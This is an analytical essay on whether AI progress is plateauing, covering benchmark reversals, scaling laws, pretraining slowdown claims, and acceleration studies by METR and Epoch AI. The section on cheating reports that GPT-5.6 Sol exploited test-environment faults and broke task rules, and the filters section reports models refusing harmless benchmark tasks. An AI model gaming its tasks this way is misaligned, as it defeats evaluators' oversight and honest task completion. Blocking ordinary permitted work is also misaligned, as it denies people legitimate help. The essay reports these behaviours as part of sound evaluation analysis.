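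The reversal in programming was even more clearly false. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had added formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, its score was 70%, compared with 52% for the March version. On a test that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia, the score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, at least partly because the scaffold could not read answers in the format that the March version used.

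Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behaviour fits these results well, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining, sometimes damages an ability. They accept that fine-tuning can suppress an ability, and if no practical prompt brings that ability back, users have lost it. James Zou, one of the study's three authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

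Silent updates make it hard to track scores over time, because two results under the same model name may come from different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that OpenAI can point at new versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

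### Trade-offs in training

Training can improve one ability while making another worse. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that o3 hallucinated, or gave false answers, about twice as often as the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. o3 also answered more questions correctly.

| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% |
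| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% |

OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, and added that it needed more research to understand why. The PersonQA figures fit this explanation if they are shares of all the questions. In that case, o1 attempted 63% of them and o3 attempted 92%. Of the 29-point increase, 12 points were correct answers and 17 were false ones. But o3 also got a larger share of its attempts wrong, 36% compared with 25% for o1.

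Whether o3 was a step back on this test depends on the penalty for a false answer. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would show o3 as an improvement. If a correct answer earns one point and a false one loses w points, o3 scores higher as long as w is below about 0.7. Someone who can easily check the answers may prefer o3, while someone who has to rely on them may prefer o1.

Later models have had similar problems. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, by three points, but The Decoder reported that it still often hallucinated. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as extremely good at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was gone. He found that most user feedback was negative.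 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its new models pleasant to work with. User impressions are weaker evidence than a controlled test, but the benchmarks OpenAI published with the model might not have detected this problem.

### Cheating and scoring rules

A model may also seem to have got worse because of how testers score its attempts to cheat. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example. On METR's standard agent scaffold, the model exploited faults in the test environment or broke the rules of a task more often than any public model METR had tested. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

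| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The first and last estimates differ by more than four and a half doublings, or about two and a half years of progress at the pace Kwa and colleagues measured. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, while counting it as success assumes it could. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

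METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that counting it that way gave GPT-5.6 a score of 11.3 hours, about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was several months older, and below Claude Mythos. The confidence interval is so wide that this score is weak evidence that progress had stopped or reversed.

METR judged from the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz concluded from OpenAI's system card that Sol was a substantial improvement over GPT-5.5 but short of Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours would therefore be as misleading as one that showed Sol to be a step backwards.

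The lowest estimate is still useful to someone who needs work done within the rules. That person gains nothing from a successful cheat, so a model that cheats more often may really be worse for them.

### Safety filters

Companies put filters on their strongest models to block help with dangerous work such as cyberattacks. If a filter also blocks a harmless test task, the model fails that task regardless of its ability.

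Refusals affected the ranking on GDPx, a test of long professional tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 2 November 2026. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. All the scores were low, so a few refused tasks could matter a lot. According to SemiAnalysis, filters had lowered the scores of both Opus 5.5 and Astra. When it removed cybersecurity, biology and alignment, three of the 11 fields, Astra moved from third to first. Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributed to the model's looser filters.

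Removing whole fields to correct for refusals also removes any real differences in ability in those fields, so Astra's rise doesn't prove that it would have come first without filters. A better test would run the same model on the same tasks with its filters on and off. Outside testers can do this only if the company helps. OpenAI, for example, gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and what it called a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions.

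If companies give their most capable models the strictest filters, refusals are likely to distort comparisons more as models improve. The public version of a new model could then score lower than its predecessor on biology or security tasks because its greater capability led the company to filter it more strictly.

### Which reversals bear on the trend

A lower score from a newer or larger model is evidence about the capability trend only if it persists when testers give the model suitable prompts, a reasonable reasoning setting and a scaffold that can parse its answers. The fall in GPT-4's programming score disappeared under those conditions. Refusals and disqualified cheating can also lower a score without any loss of capability, although they matter to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

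Inverse scaling matters more if it affects many ordinary tasks and continues at the largest sizes, because developers would then be getting less from larger models. The contest tasks could not show this, because entrants had searched for failures and many of the curves later turned upward. If accuracy peaks as reasoning gets longer, more test-time compute won't help the current model on that task. The peak is weak evidence about the next model, which may be less easily distracted.

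Of the reasons a newer or larger model might score lower, trade-offs in training are the most likely to involve a real loss. If training makes each new model better at solving problems but less reliable, a chart of scores on hard mathematics and programming tests will overstate overall progress. Combining more benchmarks helps only if some of them measure what the model lost. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which relies heavily on mathematics and programming, could keep rising while models became worse at recognising what a user wants.

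A drop in one model's score may also be temporary, since its developer can fix the problem in the next release. A drop would be much stronger evidence of a slowdown if it appeared across many kinds of task, was larger than chance could explain on each, and persisted in later models from several companies.

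## The pretraining slowdown and the shift to reasoning models

In November 2024, news reports described disappointing results from pretraining at the largest AI companies. Yet over the following year the best models improved faster than they had in 2023. Pretraining is only one source of progress, so gains from it may have slowed even while overall progress sped up. Judging whether they did requires some idea of how much improvement pretraining should have brought.

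### What the scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's error to its size, data or training compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models at DeepMind. It gives the pretraining loss L of a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens of text:

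L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal model would have because text is partly unpredictable. A / N^α is the additional loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the additional loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E, A, B, α and β from their training runs.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model only on less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses a value of about 0.35 for both exponents. When the exponents are equal, the loss is lowest when the model-size and data terms are also equal, and N and D should both grow in proportion to the square root of compute. The excess loss, meaning everything above E, is then proportional to C^(−0.175), where C is training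 compute, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of it.

The table applies this rule to an imaginary model with an irreducible loss of 1.7 and a starting excess loss of 1.

| Training compute | Loss | Fall from previous row | Fall per unit of added compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | | |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.33 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 2.15 | 0.22 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.15 | 0.00016 |
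| 10,000 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.000011 |

The gain per unit of compute falls by a factor of about 15 from each row to the next, even though the formula holds perfectly. So the law has always predicted diminishing returns. If the law broke down, a large training run would finish with a loss clearly above the curve fitted to smaller runs. Outsiders can rarely check for this, because the leading companies no longer publish the sizes, training data and losses of their best models.

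The formula also doesn't predict what a model will be able to do. Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until the loss falls below a threshold. A small fall in loss can therefore bring a large gain on one task and none on another.

### How Chinchilla revised the first laws

Developers can also cause a plateau by dividing their compute badly between model size and data. In an influential early paper on scaling laws for language models, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. By that rule, a thousandfold increase in compute would make the model about 166 times as large, with only about six times as much text.

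In practice, many developers made their models larger but hardly increased the amount of training text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion tokens.

Under the formula, progress from larger models alone has to level off. Suppose the model-size and data terms each contribute half of an excess loss of 1. Three successive tenfold increases in model size, with the same data, reduce the excess to 0.72, 0.60 and 0.54, and no further increase can bring it below 0.5. Spreading the same compute evenly between model size and data would reduce the excess to 0.67, 0.45 and 0.30.

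Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier advice partly to how Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how much a model's parameters change at each step of training. Developers usually lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took some of their losses from partway through a run, before the model had settled. Those losses were higher than they would have been if the schedule had been set to end there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that extrapolating from this early stage of training biased the advice towards larger models and shorter runs.

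Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher but did better on a wide range of tasks, scoring more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. If both exponents are 0.35 and the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, the formula implies that a model trained at that ratio could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute, so anyone who judged the value of compute from Gopher would have underestimated it.

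These numbers may not hold for larger models or different training data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models with at most about 16 billion parameters and saw slight curvature in the results. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes later evidence that developers need fewer tokens per parameter when the text is higher quality.

A shortage of text could cause a real pretraining plateau. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the formula in which repeated text counts for less than new text. If a developer runs out of new text and repetition adds little, the data term stops shrinking, and the loss levels off above E however large the model becomes. The cause is the same as in the Gopher example, but here the developer cannot fix it by moving compute from model size to data.

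### Claims of a wall, 2022 to 2024

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws were observed regularities that might not last, and that larger models had made little progress on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Later that month, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the large models of the time were badly undertrained. GPT-4, released a year later, was much better than its predecessors. Marcus was right that fluent models would remain unreliable, as the hallucination rates of o1 and o3 show, but wrong that this was a sign of an approaching limit.

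Marcus argued again in April 2024 that language models were reaching diminishing returns. In the year since GPT-4's release, several companies had caught up with it without clearly surpassing it. Although his argument fit that year's results, it was a poor forecast for the next year.

The reports of November 2024 were better supported because they drew on people inside the companies. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Employees said it was better at language tasks but might not be better at programming. In May, Sam Altman had told staff to expect a model significantly better than the last flagship. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a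 wall* summarises these reports and others that described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. The reports attributed the problems to a shortage of human-written text, rising costs and limited energy.

Orion's gain over GPT-4 could be smaller than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3 even if the scaling law still held. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, and that Orion used about ten times as much as GPT-4. If so, under the scaling law GPT-4 would remove about half of GPT-3's excess loss, and Orion would remove only about a third of GPT-4's. Orion's shortfall against Altman's forecast is harder to explain this way, since OpenAI knew how much compute it was using and still expected a larger gain.

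Most of the sources were anonymous, and Sutskever stood to benefit from the story because his new company had far less money than its rivals. He said that researchers were looking for the next thing to scale, not that AI had stopped improving. Sophie Lebrecht of the Allen Institute for AI told Tech Brew that performance had become saturated in pretraining but that there was still a lot of room in post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already previewed o1 in September 2024, and its o3 preview produced the jump on ARC-AGI-1 only a month after the reports. The reports may have been right about pretraining, but anyone who took them to mean that progress as a whole was ending was soon proved wrong.

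### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion, its largest model at the time, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The model answered without reasoning at length first. In OpenAI's tests on the AIME mathematics competition, it scored about 37%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and 87% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Larger-scale pretraining had raised the score, but training a model to reason had raised it much more, at lower cost. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API that July, after releasing a cheaper model that performed about as well on many tasks.

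GPT-5 followed in August 2025. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary of his recent essay for The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport described GPT-5 as slightly better than earlier models in some uses and worse in others. He noted that more than 4,000 people had signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. He argued that pretraining had produced the large gains of GPT-3 and GPT-4 but had become less effective, so companies had turned to post-training, which improved narrower skills. He compared post-training to tuning a car that has already been built, and expected it to lead to better products but not to further large leaps.

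Newport's account of the shift fits the other evidence. His concern that the new gains were narrower is also reasonable, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. But a modest improvement in GPT-5 is poor evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped helping, because GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate. That would make it the first new GPT flagship to use less than its predecessor.

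OpenAI could save compute this way because reinforcement learning started from a small base. Suppose a company has used 100 units of compute on pretraining and one on reinforcement learning. Two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning would raise the total from 101 units to 200. If those increases improve the model more than doubling the pretraining would, reinforcement learning is the better use of the compute, even if pretraining still follows its scaling law. A third tenfold increase would raise the total to 1,100 units. Part of the fast progress after 2024 may therefore have come from expanding reinforcement learning while it still used little compute, and that part would slow once reinforcement learning used more compute than pretraining.

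How disappointing GPT-5 looked also depended on which model people compared it with. It was a large jump from GPT-4, scoring about 24 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in between, and GPT-5's time horizon was less than twice o3's, so people who had used every model saw only a small jump. Forecasters reacted to that small jump by changing their dates for advanced AI, in some cases by years.

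Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154 points in November 2025, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4. That was four points above GPT-5, which came out a little over three months earlier, but the gain would be much smaller at the low end of the range.

### The flat spell of 2023 and 2024

From March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to May 2024, progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index looked very much like a plateau. The frontier score rose by 3.0 points in those 14 months, then by 13.9 points in the next seven. The yearly rate was about 2.6 points in the first period and 24 in the second. A forecaster who extended the slower trend from May 2024 would have expected a gain of 1.5 points by December, about a ninth of the actual gain.

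Most of the later rise came with the first reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score is fixed at 130 by convention, came out in June 2024, and o1 scored between 142 and 143 in December. The November 2024 reports of a plateau therefore appeared during one of the fastest rises in the record.

The contrast between the two periods is real but probably exaggerated. If the scores of GPT-4 and the best model of May 2024 were each about as uncertain as Gemini 3 Pro's, and the errors were independent, the true change behind the 3.0-point gain could be anywhere from a two-point fall to an eight-point rise. Even eight points in 14 months would be less than a third of the later rate. The choice of dates also matters, because a period that begins with an unusually strong release and ends just before the next advance will look slow. Over the full 21 months, the frontier rose at nearly ten points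 a year.

Changes in release timing alone can also make steady progress look faster or slower in a record of only the best public scores. Suppose companies improve their models by ten points a year and release each one six months after finishing it. If they shorten that delay to two months over the course of a year, 16 months of progress becomes public in 12, and the best public score rises by about 13 points, a third more than the actual yearly improvement. If they instead lengthen the delay from two months to six, the score rises by just under seven points, a third less than the actual improvement.

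The number of models also affects the frontier score, because every measured score includes some error. The highest score among ten equally good models will usually be further above their true level than the highest among three. If companies release more models, the frontier can rise slightly even when the new models are no better than the old ones.

Frontier-only data can also hide a slowdown in one source of progress. A model such as GPT-4.5 appears in the data only if it beats every earlier model, including reasoning models. After o1, most models that answered without long reasoning could not beat the earlier ones, so they dropped out of the data. The frontier line then mainly tracks reasoning models and shows almost nothing about whether pretraining continued to help. To measure the gains from pretraining, researchers need to compare successive models of the same kind, including those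 that set no records.

### Epoch AI's search for a change of pace

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024, and that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024.

Reasoning models could have caused the acceleration even though Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, five months before OpenAI previewed o1. Methods for dating such a change usually fit two straight lines that have to meet. If scores jump by J points and their yearly growth also rises from s to r points, the lines will meet about J / (r − s) years before the jump. With a jump of three points and growth rates of 8 and 15 points a year, that is about five months, so Epoch AI's date would fit a sudden gain in September if it used connected lines.

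A more thorough study, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, found acceleration in three of its four measures but not in WeirdML V2. For each measure, it compared eight candidate curves: a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a line with at most one bend, and five curves that accelerate by different amounts. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

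A more flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the results up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from later scores. It then added one observation at a time through the rest of the record, refitting the curves each time. This method, called expanding-window validation, resembles what a forecaster has to do. The main measure, which Epoch AI chose in advance, was the typical error over the following six months. Epoch AI also removed observations in turn, or blocks of days in the daily data, to see whether the ranking of the curves depended on any of them.

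Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures that accelerated. Reasoning models began at a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not establish a precise growth rate. The choice between them matters for forecasts because two straight lines imply steady progress, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies that progress will keep getting faster.

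WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fit the data best, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the faster progress elsewhere depended partly on what companies chose to train models to do. A change of pace may also be hard to detect in the WeirdML data because they cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

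The study has some limits as evidence against a plateau. Epoch AI separated reasoning models from the others after it was clear that they mattered, so a forecaster in early 2024 could not have used the best-performing curve. Epoch AI also points out that the "reasoning" label covers several changes that happened within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. And the study mainly compared steady progress with faster progress. Of the curves it tested, only those with separate line segments could have shown a slowdown, and none was an S-curve, the shape a Wharton School paper fits to capability data.

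### METR's study of Anthropic

Public scores omit models that companies have not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covered some of these models. METR's staff examined internal benchmark scores, records of training compute and estimates of research progress at Anthropic, and held about 15 interviews.

METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Because the interval excludes 1, chance alone is unlikely to explain the faster growth. METR's overall judgment was that the pace had doubled, but it gave a wider plausible range of 1.3 to 3 because the confidence interval does not cover doubts about what the index measures.

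*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks, so outsiders cannot compare its scores directly with those of Epoch AI's public index, the ECI. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview was roughly on trend in the ECI but ahead of the trend in Anthropic's index.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, identified only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. He argues that this reading no longer works once the internal models are included. He says the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when the latest internal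 models were added.

The evidence that most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in research is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration itself. Employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported with Mythos 5. Such reports are unreliable, and Todd cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. The company as a whole could also have sped up less than its employees did, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments and computing capacity.

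METR also listed reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. The AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If normal growth was a third faster than the rate METR used for comparison, recent progress would be only about 1.4 times the normal pace. On the other hand, METR noted that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

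Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from weighing these possibilities properly. METR kept the right to disclose only that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speedup would be commercially harmful and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but he is not a neutral judge of them.

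The study is therefore good evidence that the public record can miss a change of pace, but weaker evidence about what caused this one, and it covers only one company. A plateau in the best public scores in late 2026 could mean that models had stopped improving or that companies were holding back their best ones, and the scores alone cannot show which.

### Current claims that scaling is reaching its limits

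On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's study, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its latest five-yearly report, by a panel of 12 experts led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) says the panel concluded that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now limited by a shortage of new, high-quality data, and that the compute for leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

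The panel did not conclude that AI progress was ending, although the article's headline describes scaling as "running out of road". *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the unprecedented pace of the past five years among the panel's main findings. The panel adds that if this pace continues, the next five years should be just as surprising. The panel's claim is close to what Sutskever and Lebrecht said in 2024, and the record since then supports the part about a shift towards reasoning.

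The evidence on shortages is less settled. METR found no convincing evidence that a lack of data or compute would significantly slow Anthropic within 12 months, although it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study. The panel judged the whole field over a longer period, so both could be right. Anthropic may have enough data and money for another year while smaller developers do not, or it may have found undisclosed substitutes for human-written text.

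Some researchers doubt scaling for a different reason. In July 2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling would soon stop working. But it also reports that Sutskever and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believe larger language models will not be enough to reach human-level intelligence. LeCun's new company is developing systems that learn how the world works from images, sound and their own actions. He could be right even if scores on every current benchmark keep rising, because a model can improve steadily at measured tasks and still need more experience than a person to learn a new skill.

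## Checkable tasks and work that needs judgment

A model can improve steadily on the tasks researchers measure while its performance on other tasks hardly changes. One reason is that the easiest tasks to score are also the easiest to train on.

### Why training favours checkable work

In reinforcement learning, the training procedure needs a reward for each attempt. For a coding task, a program can run tests and return 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. In a common version, the model attempts the same task many times, and the procedure compares each reward with the group's average. It then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. A computer can repeat this continuously on thousands of tasks.

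For a research proposal or a legal strategy, the reward has to come from a person or another model, and either can be wrong. Suppose a grader recognises both good and bad attempts with probability q. The average reward for a good attempt then exceeds the average for a bad one by

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Suppose a grader gives a score of 1 to answers it judges correct and 0 to the rest. With a perfect grader, the average scores of correct and incorrect answers differ by 1. At 75% accuracy they differ by 0.5, and at 60% by 0.2. The number of attempts needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so training would need about four times as many attempts at 75% accuracy as with a perfect grader, and about 25 times as many at 60%. Extra attempts average out a grader's random mistakes but not its biases. If the grader scores long, confident answers slightly too high,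 the model learns to write them.

Some results also arrive too late to be much use in training. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

The gains of 2025 fit this explanation. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) describe striking improvements on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Since the start of that year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from about 5% to 25%, and the best score on FrontierMath from about 10% to 25%. They add that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications.

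Benchmark writers also prefer tasks that a program can score. Lee points out in Understanding AI that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks, while workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people and sometimes have unclear goals. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differ from real ones. Automatic scoring restricts the format of the answers and reduces the need for value judgments. The tasks involve no other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a single mistake.

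Plenty of paid work consists of well-specified software tasks, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. But the differences between METR's tasks and real work are a good reason to expect models to score lower in practice, and possibly to improve at a different rate.

### How an average can hide a plateau

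Suppose an index weights checkable tasks at 80% and judgment tasks at 20%. In the first year, both scores rise by 10 points, and so does the index. In the second year, the checkable score rises by 15 points and the judgment score doesn't rise. The index gains 12 points, so anyone who looks only at the index will conclude that progress has sped up, even though judgment tasks have stopped improving.

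The Epoch Capabilities Index could hide a plateau at least as well as a simple average could. It estimates a single ability for each model, so an index built mostly from programming and mathematics tests will mainly reflect those subjects. The fitting procedure gives a shallow slope to any benchmark whose scores don't follow that ability, which leaves that benchmark with little influence on the estimates.

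Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify, and WeirdML V2 showed a steady trend even within programming. Infobae reports that METR gave a similar warning about Anthropic's index. Tracking each kind of work separately would avoid this problem, but that first requires a way to measure tasks that need judgment.

### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues included some judgment tasks in METR's update of 20 November 2026. They tested public models, while METR's study of Anthropic two weeks earlier also covered unreleased ones.

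Two parts of the update bear on plateaus. One extends the time horizon with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old suite's 30-hour maximum. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase it tenfold in a year. Faisal does not give the success rate behind the figure, though METR's headline numbers normally use 50%.

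If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew by a factor of 3.3 between Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Astra in September, doubling about every four months. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of tasks, but it suggests METR's chart was flat between May and November because the old tasks had run out.

The new level is less certain than the trend. An attempt at a 100-hour task would take someone two and a half working weeks, and METR has to estimate the length of any task that nobody has completed.

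METR's original analysis of its time horizon trend treats the recorded human times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied those times and recalculated everything that depends on them. Including the uncertainty in the times widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%, and including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case.

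The doubling time is more robust because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short. If the correct length were proportional to the recorded length raised to the power 1.2, for example, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 3 months. If METR had instead overestimated its longest tasks and the power were 0.8, the doubling time would be 4.5 months, which is slower growth but not a plateau.

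Even a model with an accurately measured time horizon of a week might not be able to replace an employee for a week. METR warned in January 2026 that all the tasks in its suite were self-contained, whereas most tasks that take people months involve collaboration.

The other part of the update covers work that software cannot score. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

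These results are weak, but the evaluation-design results do not show a plateau. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, which is hard to reconcile with the newer models' rating. Perhaps a design can barely meet METR's minimum standard and still be of no use to its staff. A scale with a few verbal grades ranks the models but does not measure the distances between them, so it cannot show whether improvement was faster or slower than in coding.

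The best achievable score on the test of philosophical arguments also depends on how far competent people agree, because the standard has to come from human judgment. If they often disagree, a model's score could plateau because it has reached that limit. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed the new tests and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

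### Naam's argument from company data

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argued in September that AI was contributing too little to its own development to cause runaway progress. He estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, each unit of progress now leads to another 0.1 to 0.2 units, which lead to smaller gains in turn, for a total of 1.11 to 1.25 units. He still expected progress to be very fast by the standards of other technologies, and acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

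Part of his case was that real AI research is harder than the benchmarks. In November, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* developed this point with new data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. Naam estimates that agents can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the published charts predict.

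Naam compares these figures with a rule of thumb. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with roughly every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rule gives a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI's newest model, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours for Google's, 41 times Google's figure. He reports a gap of more than a hundredfold for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates its own development.

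The rule extends beyond anything METR had measured when its chart ended. Claude Mythos Preview has the longest 80% horizon on the chart Naam reproduces, at four hours. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so extrapolation accounts for about half of the 33-fold gap.

The two sets of task lengths are also based on different people. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist who already knows the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own specialists, a one-hour task at OpenAI might count as ten hours on METR's scale. A tenfold difference would cut the 33-fold gap to about 3.3. Naam rightly treats the difference as too small to explain his results, although it could explain most of the gap.

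### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own, grouped by how long a person would have needed. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These numbers show substantial growth even without curve fitting. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, although the longer tasks take about twice as long. The task length at which agents succeed about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months.

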